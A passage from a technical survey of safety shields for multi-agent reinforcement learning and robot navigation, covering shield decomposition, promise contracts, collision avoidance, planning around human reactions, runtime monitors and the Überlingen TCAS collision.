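On grid maps, two agents with five actions each have 25 possible pairs of actions. The central shield allowed an average of 23.30 pairs per state, and the split shields allowed 22.07. The split shields are stricter when the agents are close together, so the loss is larger where it matters most. Rewards were still similar in most tests, and neither version allowed a collision. Computing the central shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds.

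Agents in a real warehouse may also see different things. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives an example in which two agents must choose the same action in one situation and different actions in another, but only agent 1 can tell the situations apart. If the shields fix agent 1's action in advance, agent 2 cannot know whether to match it. Fixing agent 2's action instead works, because agent 1 knows whether to match it. The number of ways to choose which actions to fix grows exponentially with the number of states, so the paper's method uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for a solution to a set of logical conditions.

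In one test, two agents on a 6-by-6 grid could see only adjacent squares unless one of them switched on a flashlight. The table shows the average reward for two recharging times. The split shields in this comparison had a memory of one previous step.

| Steps to recharge | Split shields | Central shield | No shield | Violations without a shield, per 100 episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 7.2 |
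| 6 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 | 5.5 |

When the flashlight takes longer to recharge, the agents can find each other less often, and the split shields have to block more actions.

All of these methods require a model of the environment. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025) instead train neural networks from experience to produce each agent's list. They report far fewer safety violations but do not guarantee zero. The networks also need examples of unsafe combinations, so some violations have to happen first.

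### Promises in a fixed order

Splitting a central shield is fast, but it requires computing the central shield first. Brorholt and colleagues avoid that step by writing the promises first and then computing each agent's shield separately. In their example of a line of cars, each controlled car promises to keep the gap ahead of it above 0 and below 200 m. A car hit from behind stops and can no longer control its gap, so it can keep this promise only if the car behind keeps its own.

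The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield relies on no promises. The shield of the next car relies on the rearmost car's promise, and so on towards the front. Each shield needs only its car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The front car has no shield and counts as part of the environment for the others.

Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars and gave up after 12 hours, with less than 3 percent of the work done. When they reduced the maximum gap between cars from 200 m to 50 m, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the local shields took 3 seconds. At 200 m, one local shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and all nine controlled cars in a line of ten could use it.

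The same method works for a simulated chemical plant, where ten production units pass liquid to each other and to two consumers. A unit that supplies a consumer cannot promise never to run dry unless the units that feed it make the same promise. The order therefore runs from the first suppliers to the last. Computing all the shields took less than a second.

Brorholt and colleagues wrote these promises by hand and say that finding suitable ones is "an art". Their method also doesn't guarantee the best performance for the team. The trained, shielded cars scored a total of 26,435, where a lower score means smaller gaps. The best unshielded team scored 16,854 by driving so close together that it risked crashes.

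### Why circular promises need a joint check

The order of the promises prevents circular reasoning in the proof. Suppose the two agents from the first example each promise only that (1,1) will never happen. To compute agent 1's shield, the designer assumes that agent 2 keeps this promise and removes (1,1) from the model. If agent 1 chooses 1, the only remaining combination is (1,0), which is safe, so the shield allows 1. Agent 2's shield allows 1 for the same reason. Both agents can then choose 1 and collide, because each proof assumed what it was supposed to establish.

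Some circular promises are sound, however. Suppose Brorholt and colleagues' cars drive around a ring road. Every car has another behind it, so no car can come first in the order. But if no cars have crashed so far, and each car chooses an action that keeps it from hitting the car ahead during the next second, then no cars crash in that second either. The same argument applies to every later second, so no car can be the first to break its promise.

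Adalat and colleagues make this kind of reasoning safe by checking the whole contract at once. They use a version of the procedure that finds the safe set. Each state x records the state of the environment and whether any promise has been broken. Let W₀ contain the states in which every promise is still intact. Then

Wₖ₊₁ = all x in Wₖ for which there are non-empty lists R₁, …, Rₙ, one for each agent, such that every combination of actions from the lists leads only to states in Wₖ

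The contract passes if the promises together imply the team's safety rule and the starting state is still in the set when the set stops shrinking. Each agent then receives its own list for every state, and must be able to work out from what it observes which list applies.

In the two-action example, the lists {0,1} and {0,1} fail this check because they allow (1,1), while {0,1} and {0} pass. The proof is sound because it tests the combinations that the finished shields will allow, including those in which every agent relies on every other.

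Several contracts can pass, and some may be much better for the team than others. The software collects them before training starts, then tries each one for a block of episodes. After that, it favours contracts that have recently earned high rewards and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. In the two-action example, it can learn that a promise by agent 2 is worth more than the same promise by agent 1. There is no proof that this search always settles on the best contract.

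In one of Adalat and colleagues' six test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If its shield cannot rely on the others to stay on their plates, the shield has to keep the runner out of the doorways. If the others promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, the runner can go through.

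In three of the environments, including a warehouse where robots queue to deliver shelves, no set of separate shields could enforce the chosen safety rule without promises. Where such shields existed, agents with contracts earned more reward and performed nearly as well as a centrally controlled team. The searches considered up to 12,001 contracts, and at most 390 passed in any environment. Training took about as long as with ordinary separate shields, not counting the time spent finding the contracts. Each setting had only three training runs, so small differences in reward may be due to chance.

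### Sharing one avoiding manoeuvre

Robots can also divide the work of avoiding a collision instead of giving one the right of way. In *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (van den Berg, Guy and colleagues, 2011), each robot observes the other's position and velocity and calculates the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision within a set time. It makes half of that change and relies on the other robot to make the other half.

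Suppose two round robots, each 1 m wide, drive straight at each other, both at 1 m/s. They will touch if their centres come within 1 m. To avoid this when the centres are 10 m apart, their relative velocity has to change by 0.2 m/s, mostly sideways, so each robot changes its own velocity by half of that, 0.1 m/s. If both do this, they barely miss each other, so a real system would add a margin.

If one robot does nothing, the other's half of the manoeuvre would leave their centres only 0.5 m apart as they pass, and they would collide. But the working robot repeats the calculation, each time making half of the change that is still missing. If it does so ten times a second, it will have made almost the whole manoeuvre by itself after one second. The remaining shortfall is about a millimetre, which a small margin covers.

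This works only if the robot has enough time and can manoeuvre sharply enough. Suppose the robots come around a rack and first see each other when their centres are 2 m apart, half a second before they would touch. The required change is now 1 m/s. If each robot can change its velocity by at most 0.5 m/s in that time, they can barely avoid the collision, and only if both are working.

The robots also have to agree on which side to pass. In an exactly head-on encounter, both sides are equally good, so the fleet needs a rule such as passing on the right. If one robot still follows an old rule and steers left, both move sideways towards the same wall at the same speed. Their relative velocity does not change, so they remain on course to collide even though each is making its half of the manoeuvre.

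In a crowd, an agent may have no velocity that satisfies the conditions for every neighbour. Van den Berg and colleagues' method then picks the velocity that violates the conditions least, which may not prevent a collision.

### When one member does not comply

Melcer and colleagues state in their 2024 paper that their method assumes all agents follow the protocol. The proofs for the other team shields need a similar assumption. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, Melcer and colleagues in their 2022 paper, Brorholt and colleagues, and Adalat and colleagues all tested teams in which either every controlled agent had a working shield or none did. We found no experiment in which one member of a shielded team had no shield, a faulty one or an old contract, so the effects of these cases have to be worked out from the methods.

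The two-action example shows that a missing shield does less harm in some arrangements than in others. In the table, an agent without a shield may choose either action at any time.

| Arrangement | Safe combinations allowed | If agent 1 has no shield | If agent 2 has no shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No promises | (0,0) | Still safe | Still safe |
| Agent 2 promises 0 | (0,0), (1,0) | Still safe | (1,1) possible |
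| Agent 1 promises 0 | (0,0), (0,1) | (1,1) possible | Still safe |
| Central shield | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | (1,1) possible | (1,1) possible |

Without promises, the team is the most restricted, but it stays safe if either shield is missing. The central shield is the least restrictive, but it fails if either agent ignores it. With one promise, only the agent that made it has to comply for the team to stay safe. A designer choosing between contracts could therefore give the promises to the agents with the most reliable shields, even if another contract would earn slightly more.

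**Central and factored shields.** If a robot ignores the central shield, the team may not carry out the combination of actions the shield approved, and the guarantee fails for the whole team. A fault in the central shield itself can also affect every robot at once. Factored shields should limit the damage from a disobedient robot. If it enters an area without permission, the guarantee fails there, but the shields in other areas still work until it reaches them.

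Split shields can fail in the same way as promises, but it is harder to see who depends on whom, because the splitting procedure may give the right of way to different agents in different states. Copying one shield to many robots also copies its errors. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their models that contained "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate ones. If every local shield comes from the same wrong model, the shields do not provide independent protection. The 2024 paper recommends redundant systems for any safety-critical process.

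**Ordered promises.** The order shows which agents lose protection when one has no shield. Suppose the controlled cars in a line are numbered from 1 at the back to 9 near the front, and car 5 has no shield. Cars 1 to 4 do not rely on its promise, so their proofs still hold, as long as the model allows for a car ahead that stops suddenly after a crash. The proofs for cars 6 to 9 fail because they rely, directly or through other cars, on car 5 not hitting the car in front. An agent with an unreliable shield is best placed last in the order, where no other agent relies on it. In a line of cars, though, their positions on the road determine the order.

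Adalat and colleagues' theorem requires every agent to choose from its list at every step. If one agent does not, the theorem guarantees nothing for any of them, although a particular team may still be safe, as the table shows. The designer can check this in advance by replacing one agent's list with everything the agent can physically do, keeping the other lists unchanged, and testing whether the team can reach an unsafe state. A team of ten needs ten such checks to cover every case in which a single shield is missing.

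Old contracts can cause a collision even if every shield works perfectly. Suppose agent 1 still uses the contract in which agent 2 promises 0, while agent 2 has switched to the one in which agent 1 promises 0. Both contracts passed the joint check, but each agent relies on a promise that the other isn't keeping, so both may choose 1 and collide.

To prevent this, Adalat and colleagues let agents change contracts only between episodes, after all the agents have agreed on the next contract and returned to a starting state it covers. A warehouse that runs day and night has no episodes. Its operator could stop every robot in a position the new contract covers, confirm that all of them have installed the contract, and only then let them move again. A robot that does not confirm would have to stay parked, or the others would need shields that treat it as an outsider.

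## Allowing for how others react to the shielded agent

Nothing guarantees how human drivers will behave, but they do respond to what a robot does. A driver may slow down to let a car merge, or brake because the car ahead has braked. If the designer assumes that drivers behave independently of the shielded agent, the shield may keep the car from merging into any gap, because its predictions never include anyone making room. It may also brake so suddenly that the driver behind cannot stop in time. When the shielded agent gets a new policy, people may no longer behave as they did in the recordings used to train its predictor.

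### The frozen robot problem

Suppose an automated car has to merge into a slow lane where everyone drives at 10 m/s and every gap is 15 m long. The shield assumes that the car in front brakes at up to 8 m/s². With the same response time and brakes as in the earlier 30 m/s examples, the safe-distance formula gives 9.1 m. The merging car is 5 m long and needs the safe distance both ahead and behind, so it needs a gap of about 23.2 m. If the predictor forecasts that every driver will keep her speed, no gap is long enough and the car waits forever. But if one driver slowed to 8 m/s for 4.1 seconds, the gap in front of her would grow by 8.2 m and the car could merge.

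The forecast may be accurate for the drivers in the recordings, who kept their speed because nobody was trying to merge. It also stays accurate while the car waits without signalling, so more data from the waiting car would not correct it.

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies this problem in dense crowds, where a planner can classify every path forward as unsafe and stop the robot. Other researchers had mostly tried to solve it by predicting each person's movement more precisely. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that this cannot work in general, because a robot can freeze even with perfect information about where everyone will walk.

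For his argument, Trautman supposes that people's paths are fixed in advance, whatever the robot does, so the robot has to find a route through the space they leave free. As more people enter the same floor area, the penalty for the best route, which includes its length and any collisions, rises without limit. Uncertainty makes this worse by spreading each person's possible positions over a larger area, but the problem remains even without uncertainty. Three people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor for such a robot even if they would step aside for it. In one of Trautman's trials, a robot that did not allow for cooperation swerved so far to avoid people that it hit a wall.

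Trautman's remedy is to predict the robot's path together with everyone else's. His model starts with a separate forecast for each agent, including the robot. It then makes combinations of paths less likely if they bring agents close together. For each pair of agents and each time step, it multiplies the probability of the combination by

1 − α exp(−d²/(2h²))

where d is the distance between the two agents, and α and h are constants. With α = 0.99, this factor is 0.01 if the agents are in the same place, 0.40 if they are h apart, and 0.99 if they are three times as far apart as that. The robot looks for the most likely combination of paths and follows its own part. That combination can include people moving aside for the robot as well as the robot moving aside for them.

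Trautman tested several planners in 488 runs in a busy cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. At densities near one person per square metre, the full version of his model, which also estimates where people are heading, performed about as well as a person steering the robot remotely. A planner that left out cooperation and predicted each person independently behaved unsafely more than three times as often. These results are measured frequencies, and the model provides no proof that the robot will avoid collisions.

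*Frozone* (2020) describes a method that calculates where a robot might freeze and steers it around that area. The method made freezing less common in moderately dense crowds but could not prevent it entirely without people's cooperation.

### Counting on others to make room

A planner can also rely too heavily on cooperation. Trautman considers a model in which everyone gives way to whatever path the robot chooses. He rejects it because the planner would then act as if the robot fully controlled the crowd, which would make the robot aggressive and potentially dangerous.

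In the merging example, a car that relies on the driver behind it to yield might move into the middle of a 15 m gap, 5 m in front of her. If she instead accelerates at 1 m/s² to close the gap, she reaches the car's rear bumper in 3.2 seconds.

Trautman's joint model can recover from this kind of mistake, because a person's observed movements gradually outweigh the initial assumption that she will cooperate. But the robot has to approach her to find out whether she will. A slow robot in a cafeteria can usually turn away if she doesn't, but a car halfway into a lane may have nowhere to go.

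A designer can use other drivers' reactions without relying on them in the proof. The planner can signal and wait for someone to slow down, while the shield allows the lane change only after the sensors measure a gap of at least 23.2 m. If nobody makes room, the car waits rather than taking a risk, and the wait may be long where drivers yield only once another car has started to move over.

### Assuming only a backup action

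Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, ask for less than courtesy. They let a person do almost anything, provided she takes some evasive action when she needs to. Their guarantee relies on the following assumptions:

- She puts avoiding a collision above everything else.
- She allows for the possibility that the robot will take its own backup action, such as braking gradually.
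- If she has no plan that is certain to avoid a collision, she takes some action from a known set, such as braking at a minimum rate or harder while steering within certain limits.

Before each action, the shield checks whether the agents could still recover afterwards.

1. Calculate the state that the proposed action would lead to.
2. From there, assume that the robot takes its backup action at every step, and that the person may take any action in her backup set.
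3. For each step, calculate a region that contains every state they could reach.
4. Allow the proposed action if no region contains a collision and both agents are certain to be at rest by the end. Otherwise, take the backup action.

The regions are larger than necessary because exact ones would take too long to compute. The shield may therefore reject a safe action, but if the assumptions hold, it never allows an action from which the agents cannot recover.

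Suppose the check fails and the robot starts to brake. The agents could still recover at the previous step, so they avoid a collision if the person now takes a backup action. If she does something else, by assumption she has a plan that avoids a collision even if the robot brakes. Inala and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that the robot stays safe indefinitely if both agents start at rest.

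For example, suppose a forklift approaches a crossing at 4 m/s, and the designer assumes that the driver will brake at 1 m/s² or more if necessary. The driver then needs at most 8 m to stop. If she is 10 m away, the robot may enter the crossing, whereas a worst-case shield would keep it out because she might not brake at all. However, the published check assumes that she brakes from the first step. If she takes a second to react, she will still be moving at 2 m/s when she reaches the crossing. The method allows the backup set to change over time, so a designer can add this delay.

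The robot's backup action also has to be safe for the people behind the robot. Suppose the robot is a car travelling at 15 m/s, and another car follows 15 m behind at the same speed. The follower takes one second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the shield brakes at 8 m/s², the follower hits the robot at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). If the shield brakes at 4 m/s², the gap never falls below 9 m. But gentler braking doubles the robot's stopping distance, from 14 to 28 m, so the shield has to intervene earlier.

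Inala and colleagues therefore make their robot brake gradually. They also tested other backup actions in simulation. On a motorway, the robot could pull over to the right-most lane, and at a junction, it could drive on until it had cleared the junction and then brake. This took slightly longer than braking at once, but the robot never stopped in the middle of the junction.

The main tests covered merging, crossing another car's path and turning left across traffic. The shield supervised an aggressive controller that ignored people and headed straight for its goal. Inala and colleagues compared this shielded controller with a more cautious, unshielded planner that predicted people would keep their current velocity.

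With simulated people, the shielded robot had no unsafe runs in results averaged over 100 simulations. It was also much faster than the cautious planner, which had some unsafe runs. Inala and colleagues then had 18 people control the other car with a keyboard, asking them to put safety first but to drive aggressively and try to reach their goal before the robot. With these drivers, the shielded robot had some unsafe runs, and the cautious planner was somewhat safer, but the shielded robot still reached its goal much sooner.

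The perfect result in simulation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Inala and colleagues had tuned the backup actions to be as aggressive as possible while still keeping the robot safe with the simulated people. The failures with real people suggest that some participants did not brake as the shield assumed, or did not expect the robot to brake. Driving with arrow keys may have contributed. Inala and colleagues suggest using more conservative settings and tuning them to data from human drivers. The designer would then need evidence of how hard people brake in an emergency, which is also needed to set the limits in responsibility-sensitive safety.

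### Planning around future overrides

A planner that does not account for the shield may keep choosing efficient paths that the shield blocks. Each override can cause sudden braking or swerving, which other drivers have to react to. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) presents a planner that predicts when the shield would intervene and tries to avoid those situations.

The planner uses the Boltzmann model and keeps weights on the other driver's possible intentions and on β. It doesn't have time to examine every possible future, so it builds a scenario tree, a small sample of futures that branch from the present.

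1. Start from the current state and the current weights.
2. Simulate one future, in which the other driver takes her most likely actions and the robot follows a quick approximate policy. Wherever the shield would override the robot, use the override instead.
3. Return to an early point in the tree and try several other actions that the driver might take there. Keep the one that leads to the most different future.
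4. Repeat until the tree has 70 states.
5. Choose the robot's actions for the whole tree at once, giving likelier futures more weight. Where two futures have not yet branched apart, the robot must take the same action in both, because it cannot yet tell which one will happen.

The robot carries out only the first action and then builds a new tree. In the tests, choosing the actions took about 60 milliseconds on average, well within the 0.2-second time step.

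Hu and colleagues compared SHARP with two other planners. All three used the same worst-case shield and the same method of inferring the driver's intentions. One of the other planners ignored collisions and relied on the shield to prevent them. The other, the main baseline, added a penalty for getting too close to the other car but did not predict the shield's overrides.

The tests included overtaking on a motorway and crossing a junction, each with 50 human trajectories from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. A third test repeated the overtaking task 50 times with a simulated driver who responded to the robot car and sometimes changed lanes at random. Across these tests, SHARP improved average performance by at least 16 percent over the baseline. In one overtaking run, it predicted that the driver ahead would move right, stayed behind her without triggering the shield, and passed once the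 lane was clear.

Hu and colleagues assumed that the driver does not react to the robot, to keep the calculation fast. They acknowledge that ignoring her reactions to the robot's future decisions can limit performance. The recorded drivers could not react, so only the test with the simulated driver provides evidence on this point. In that test, β fell because the driver's reactions did not fit the model.

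Ignoring reactions makes SHARP less efficient but not less safe, because the shield still protects against the worst case. The planner would not help in the merging example, because its tree would contain no future in which a driver slows down because the car has signalled.

### When a new policy changes people's behaviour

Worst-case guarantees hold however others react, and those based on traffic rules or backup actions hold as long as people's reactions stay within the assumed set. Guarantees based on past frequencies or prediction errors are more fragile. For example, a conformal margin depends on errors recorded under the robot's old policy, but adding the margin changes that policy, and a pedestrian may respond differently once the robot gives her more room.

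Binny called this an endogenous distribution shift and tested it with simulated vehicles that avoid each other. Only the robot used a conformal margin in the two-vehicle test, while all the vehicles did in the three-vehicle test. The table compares calibrating once with calibrating repeatedly, with and without retraining the predictor each time. A miss means a vehicle's actual position fell outside the predicted region. A successful run reaches the goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

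| Vehicles | Calibration | Misses allowed | Actual misses | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Once | 15% | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Repeated | 15% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Repeated, with retraining | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | Once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Repeated | 10% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Repeated, with retraining | 10% | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

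With two vehicles, a single calibration made the robot too cautious, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three, it produced about four times as many misses as the target allowed. A designer therefore cannot assume that the shift will always make an old margin safer or always more dangerous. In the two-vehicle case, repeated calibration helped the robot reach its goal more often but did not reduce collisions.

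Binny's guarantee applies only once the process has settled, meaning that using the latest margin no longer changes how the other agents behave. The proof that it settles assumes that each change in behaviour causes a smaller change in the next round. In the three-vehicle test without retraining, the margins began to change again when the process ran longer.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, developed a guarantee that also covers the rounds before the process settles. They start with a margin that is large enough for the robot's initial policy. After each batch of runs, they calculate q, the margin that fits the errors observed under the current policy. Before changing the policy, they add an allowance M for the largest effect the change could have on anyone's path:

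new margin = q + M

This is circular, because M depends on the new policy, and the new policy depends on the new margin. To solve it, they assume that changing the margin by one metre changes people's paths by at most κ metres. If q is no larger than the old margin r, the smallest new margin that satisfies the equation is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In a test with simulated quadcopters, κ was 0.6 and the initial margin was 8 m. The first batch of errors gave a q of about 1.31 m, but the formula reduced the margin only to 3.82 m, which included 2.51 m to allow for the effects of the new policy. After a few more rounds, the margin was about 1 m.

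The target in the experiments was 95 percent confidence that each new policy would keep the robot safe in at least 90 percent of runs. This requires at least 150 runs per round under the paper's formula. The 5 percent chance of error applies to each policy change separately, so the chance that at least one margin is too small can grow with every round.

In another simulation, a pedestrian moved away from a car, but the predictor did not account for this reaction. With the allowance, her path stayed within the predicted region at least as often as the target required. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated without the allowance, the share of paths within the region fell almost to zero in the early rounds, although a path could leave the region without a collision.

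The quadcopter test used a safety filter that changed the proposed action as little as possible. This test provides less evidence for the allowance, because the robot avoided collisions under every calibration method. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so changes to the robot's policy had little effect on them.

The guarantee requires people's reactions to be roughly proportional to the change in the robot's actions. A driver deciding whether to yield may not react this way. If the robot car arrives slightly later, she may go first instead of waiting, which may change her position a few seconds afterwards by many metres. The formula also requires κ to be less than 1, and the proof that the margins settle requires it to be less than 1/3. In the quadcopter test, the margins settled with κ at 0.6, a case the proof does not cover.

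People may also change their behaviour while the robot's policy stays the same, like the forklift drivers who learn that the robot always stops. The allowance M is then zero, so the margin can become too small unless the operator keeps recording errors and recalibrating.

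## Detecting a broken assumption and falling back

A driver can break the shield's assumption in the middle of an encounter, when recalibrating between batches of runs would come too late. To respond in time, the shield needs a monitor, a program that checks while the system runs whether the other agents are staying within the assumed behaviour set. Waiting for better evidence before raising an alarm tends to reduce false alarms, but it leaves the shield less time to act.

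### What a monitor can check

If the assumption is a limit on some behaviour, the monitor can measure that behaviour directly. Suppose the shield assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², and the monitor raises an alarm when it estimates more than 9 m/s² from two speed measurements. If each measurement has a typical error of 0.1 m/s and they are taken 0.1 s apart, the estimate has a typical error of 1.4 m/s², and a car braking at exactly 8 m/s² sets off a false alarm in 24 percent of checks. Taking the measurements 0.5 s apart reduces the error to 0.28 m/s², but the car ahead could then brake too hard for nearly half a second before the monitor detects it.

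If the assumption is a probability, no single action breaks it, so the monitor has to look for a run of unlikely ones. The model-confidence update does this, as does a simpler running score. Suppose the model gives a forklift driver a 1 percent chance of refusing to yield, and the designer worries about drivers who refuse 20 percent of the time. The score starts at 1. The monitor multiplies it by 20 after each refusal (0.20/0.01) and by about 0.81 after each yield (0.80/0.99). For a driver who fits the model, the chance that the score ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. A driver who refuses 20 percent of the time typically takes about 16 encounters to reach it, and one of the earlier refusals may already have caused a collision. A long run of yields also pushes the score close to zero, so the designer has to restart it now and then, and each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm.

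Robots that rely on each other's promises can also send regular messages to confirm that their shields are working. If a robot sends one every 0.1 s and the network loses 1 percent of them at random, an alarm triggered by a single missing message will go off falsely about every 10 seconds. Waiting for three missing messages in a row reduces false alarms to about one every 28 hours. Real losses come in bursts, for example when a rack blocks the signal, so the actual rate is probably higher.

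| Check | Alarm rule | Typical delay | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Braking limit | Speeds measured 0.1 s apart | 0.1 s | 24% of checks at the limit |
| Braking limit | Speeds measured 0.5 s apart | 0.5 s | 0.02% of checks at the limit |
| Refusals to yield | Score of 100 | About 11 encounters | At most 1 driver in 100 |
| Refusals to yield | Score of 1,000 | About 16 encounters | At most 1 driver in 1,000 |
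| Regular messages | 1 missing | 0.1 s | Every 10 seconds |
| Regular messages | 3 missing in a row | 0.3 s | Every 28 hours |

Contradictory messages can give an earlier warning than any of these. If two robots report different contracts, the monitor can stop both before either moves. If a robot reports that it is waiting while the sensors show it moving, the monitor can raise an alarm after that one message, but the alarm will be false if the robot set off just after sending the message.

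### Why falling back can be too late

Suppose a shield assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s², and is designed to switch to a limit of 10 m/s² if the monitor detects harder braking. With both cars at 30 m/s, as in the safe-distance example, the follower needs a gap of 20.33 m under the first limit and 50.33 m under the second. If the gap is 30 m, the follower has 9.67 m to spare if the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², but is 20.33 m short if it brakes at 10 m/s².

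The shield allows this gap. If the car ahead then brakes at 10 m/s², a perfect monitor would detect it immediately, but the follower can still brake at only 6 m/s². In the worst case the formula covers, the follower hits the stationary car at about 15.6 m/s (56 km/h). Switching the shield to the higher limit once the car ahead brakes still leaves the gap 20 metres too short.

The same problem can arise with any pair of assumed behaviour sets when one contains the other. Let V₆ and V₁₀ be the values of a state under the two braking limits. V₁₀ is never larger than V₆. In states where V₆ is positive and V₁₀ is negative, the shield lets the agent continue, but no action is safe against the larger set. In the example, these states are the gaps between 20.33 and 50.33 m. A planner designed to save time will keep the gap close to 20.33 m, so the car may spend most of its journey in this range.

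Falling back can still be worthwhile, because the car ahead may brake hard only for a moment and the follower can leave more room afterwards. If the follower slows to 28 m/s while the car ahead stays at 30, the required gap drops to 39.33 m and the actual gap grows by 2 m every second. Starting from a 30 m gap, the follower regains a guarantee against hard braking after about five seconds, if the car ahead doesn't brake hard before then.

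### Preparing for a violation in advance

The most reliable remedy is to always keep a backup manoeuvre that is valid against the larger set. But this is the same as a shield for the larger set with a planner that expects moderate braking. In car following it needs the full 50.33 m, so assuming the smaller set saves no space.

A designer can get some of the space back by protecting against a limited number of violations. Let S₀ be the ordinary safe set for the assumed behaviour set A, and let Sₖ contain the states that are safe if the other agents leave A at most k times. A state belongs to Sₖ if the shielded agent has an action after which

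- every move in A leads to a state in Sₖ, and
- every other physically possible move leads to a state in Sₖ₋₁.

Suppose the warehouse combines the two earlier aisle rules, so that no forklift may enter while the robot is inside and a driver who meets the robot must back out. If the designer allows for one violation, the robot can drive into the empty aisle. A forklift might still enter, but that would use up the one violation, so the driver would then back out. If the designer allows for two violations, the driver might enter and then drive on, so the robot has to wait outside.

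This approach suits brief mistakes. If the shield checks ten times a second, a car that brakes too hard for three seconds breaks the assumption 30 times, so a small k offers little protection against it.

The designer can also limit how fast trust grows. Suppose a shield initially assumes that each new car ahead can brake at up to 10 m/s², then lowers that limit by 0.1 m/s² for every minute of ordinary driving, down to 6 m/s². After five minutes the limit is 9.5 m/s² and the required gap is 47.96 m, only 2.4 m less than at the start. Slow trust prevents a few seconds of good behaviour from greatly reducing the required gap, but it saves little space in short encounters. It also doesn't protect against a driver who brakes hard for the first time after 40 minutes.

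If neither remedy leaves enough room to work, the designer has to accept some risk and state it. For example, if the car ahead brakes harder than assumed once in 100,000 hours, and the follower spends 40 percent of its time at gaps too short for this, the two will coincide about once in 250,000 hours. A fleet that drives a million hours a year should expect about four such events a year. This may be an underestimate, because hard braking is more common in dense traffic, where gaps are also shorter.

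### The Überlingen collision

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners is a shield that acts through the pilots. It tracks nearby aircraft by their radio transponders and estimates the time until each one's closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before that point and gives an instruction, called a resolution advisory, at about 35 seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend.

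On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two planes died. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths, and a single controller in Zurich was directing them while also handling an approach on another screen.

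| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS traffic warning | TCAS traffic warning |
| 43 | Level flight | Controller begins an instruction to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend"; the crew complies | TCAS: "climb"; the crew starts to descend |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | Descending at about 1,900 ft/min |
| 8 | Descending at about 2,500 ft/min | TCAS: "increase climb"; the descent continues |
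| 0 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

When the Tupolev's TCAS called for a climb, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed this out. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Seven seconds after the advisory, the controller repeated his instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 23 seconds after their advisory, but the controller did not hear them.

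TCAS was designed on the assumption that each crew would start to follow an advisory within five seconds and would not do the opposite. A EUROCONTROL simulation cited by the BFU showed that the first pair of advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. But the Tupolev's manual and international rules only weakly supported this assumption. The manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory, but it also called air traffic control the most important means of avoiding collisions. International rules left pilots free to use their own judgement. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, says that each crew followed the procedures it had learned. This is only partly true of the Tupolev's crew, given the prohibition in their manual.

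### Why no reversal came

Version 7 of TCAS, which both aircraft carried, could reverse a pair of advisories so that the Boeing would climb and the Tupolev descend. This would have matched what the Tupolev was already doing. But TCAS never issued a reversal, because it first required all of the following conditions:

- At least 9 seconds have passed since the first advisory.
- At least 4 seconds remain before the calculated collision.
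- The new directions would produce a larger separation than the old ones, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

The time conditions left a window of about 23 seconds. The last condition required the Boeing to be more than 100 feet above the Tupolev already, but both aircraft were descending at similar rates and stayed too close in altitude. The designers had included these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have reduced pilots' trust in the system. Here, the conditions blocked the fallback even though one crew really was doing the opposite of its advisory.

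When the aircraft did not separate, TCAS instead strengthened its original advisories. The Boeing's crew obeyed the instruction to descend faster, which brought the aircraft closer in altitude.

Eight seconds after the Tupolev was advised to climb, and 28 seconds before the collision, its own computer recorded a descent of 1,072 feet per minute, which was evidence of a broken assumption. If TCAS had told the Boeing to climb 22 seconds before the collision, and its crew had responded within five seconds and accelerated at the usual rate to a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft would have passed roughly 800 feet apart, assuming the Tupolev kept descending at 2,000 feet per minute. A late fallback could have worked here because the Boeing could escape in the other direction, an option that a car following another in a single lane lacks.

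Engineers had already developed a proposal to change the reversal logic, known as CP112, in 2000, according to EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004). The BFU reports that with this change TCAS would have issued a reversal, and that the aircraft would have had enough vertical separation if the Boeing's crew had followed it. The modified system depends on only one crew complying instead of both.

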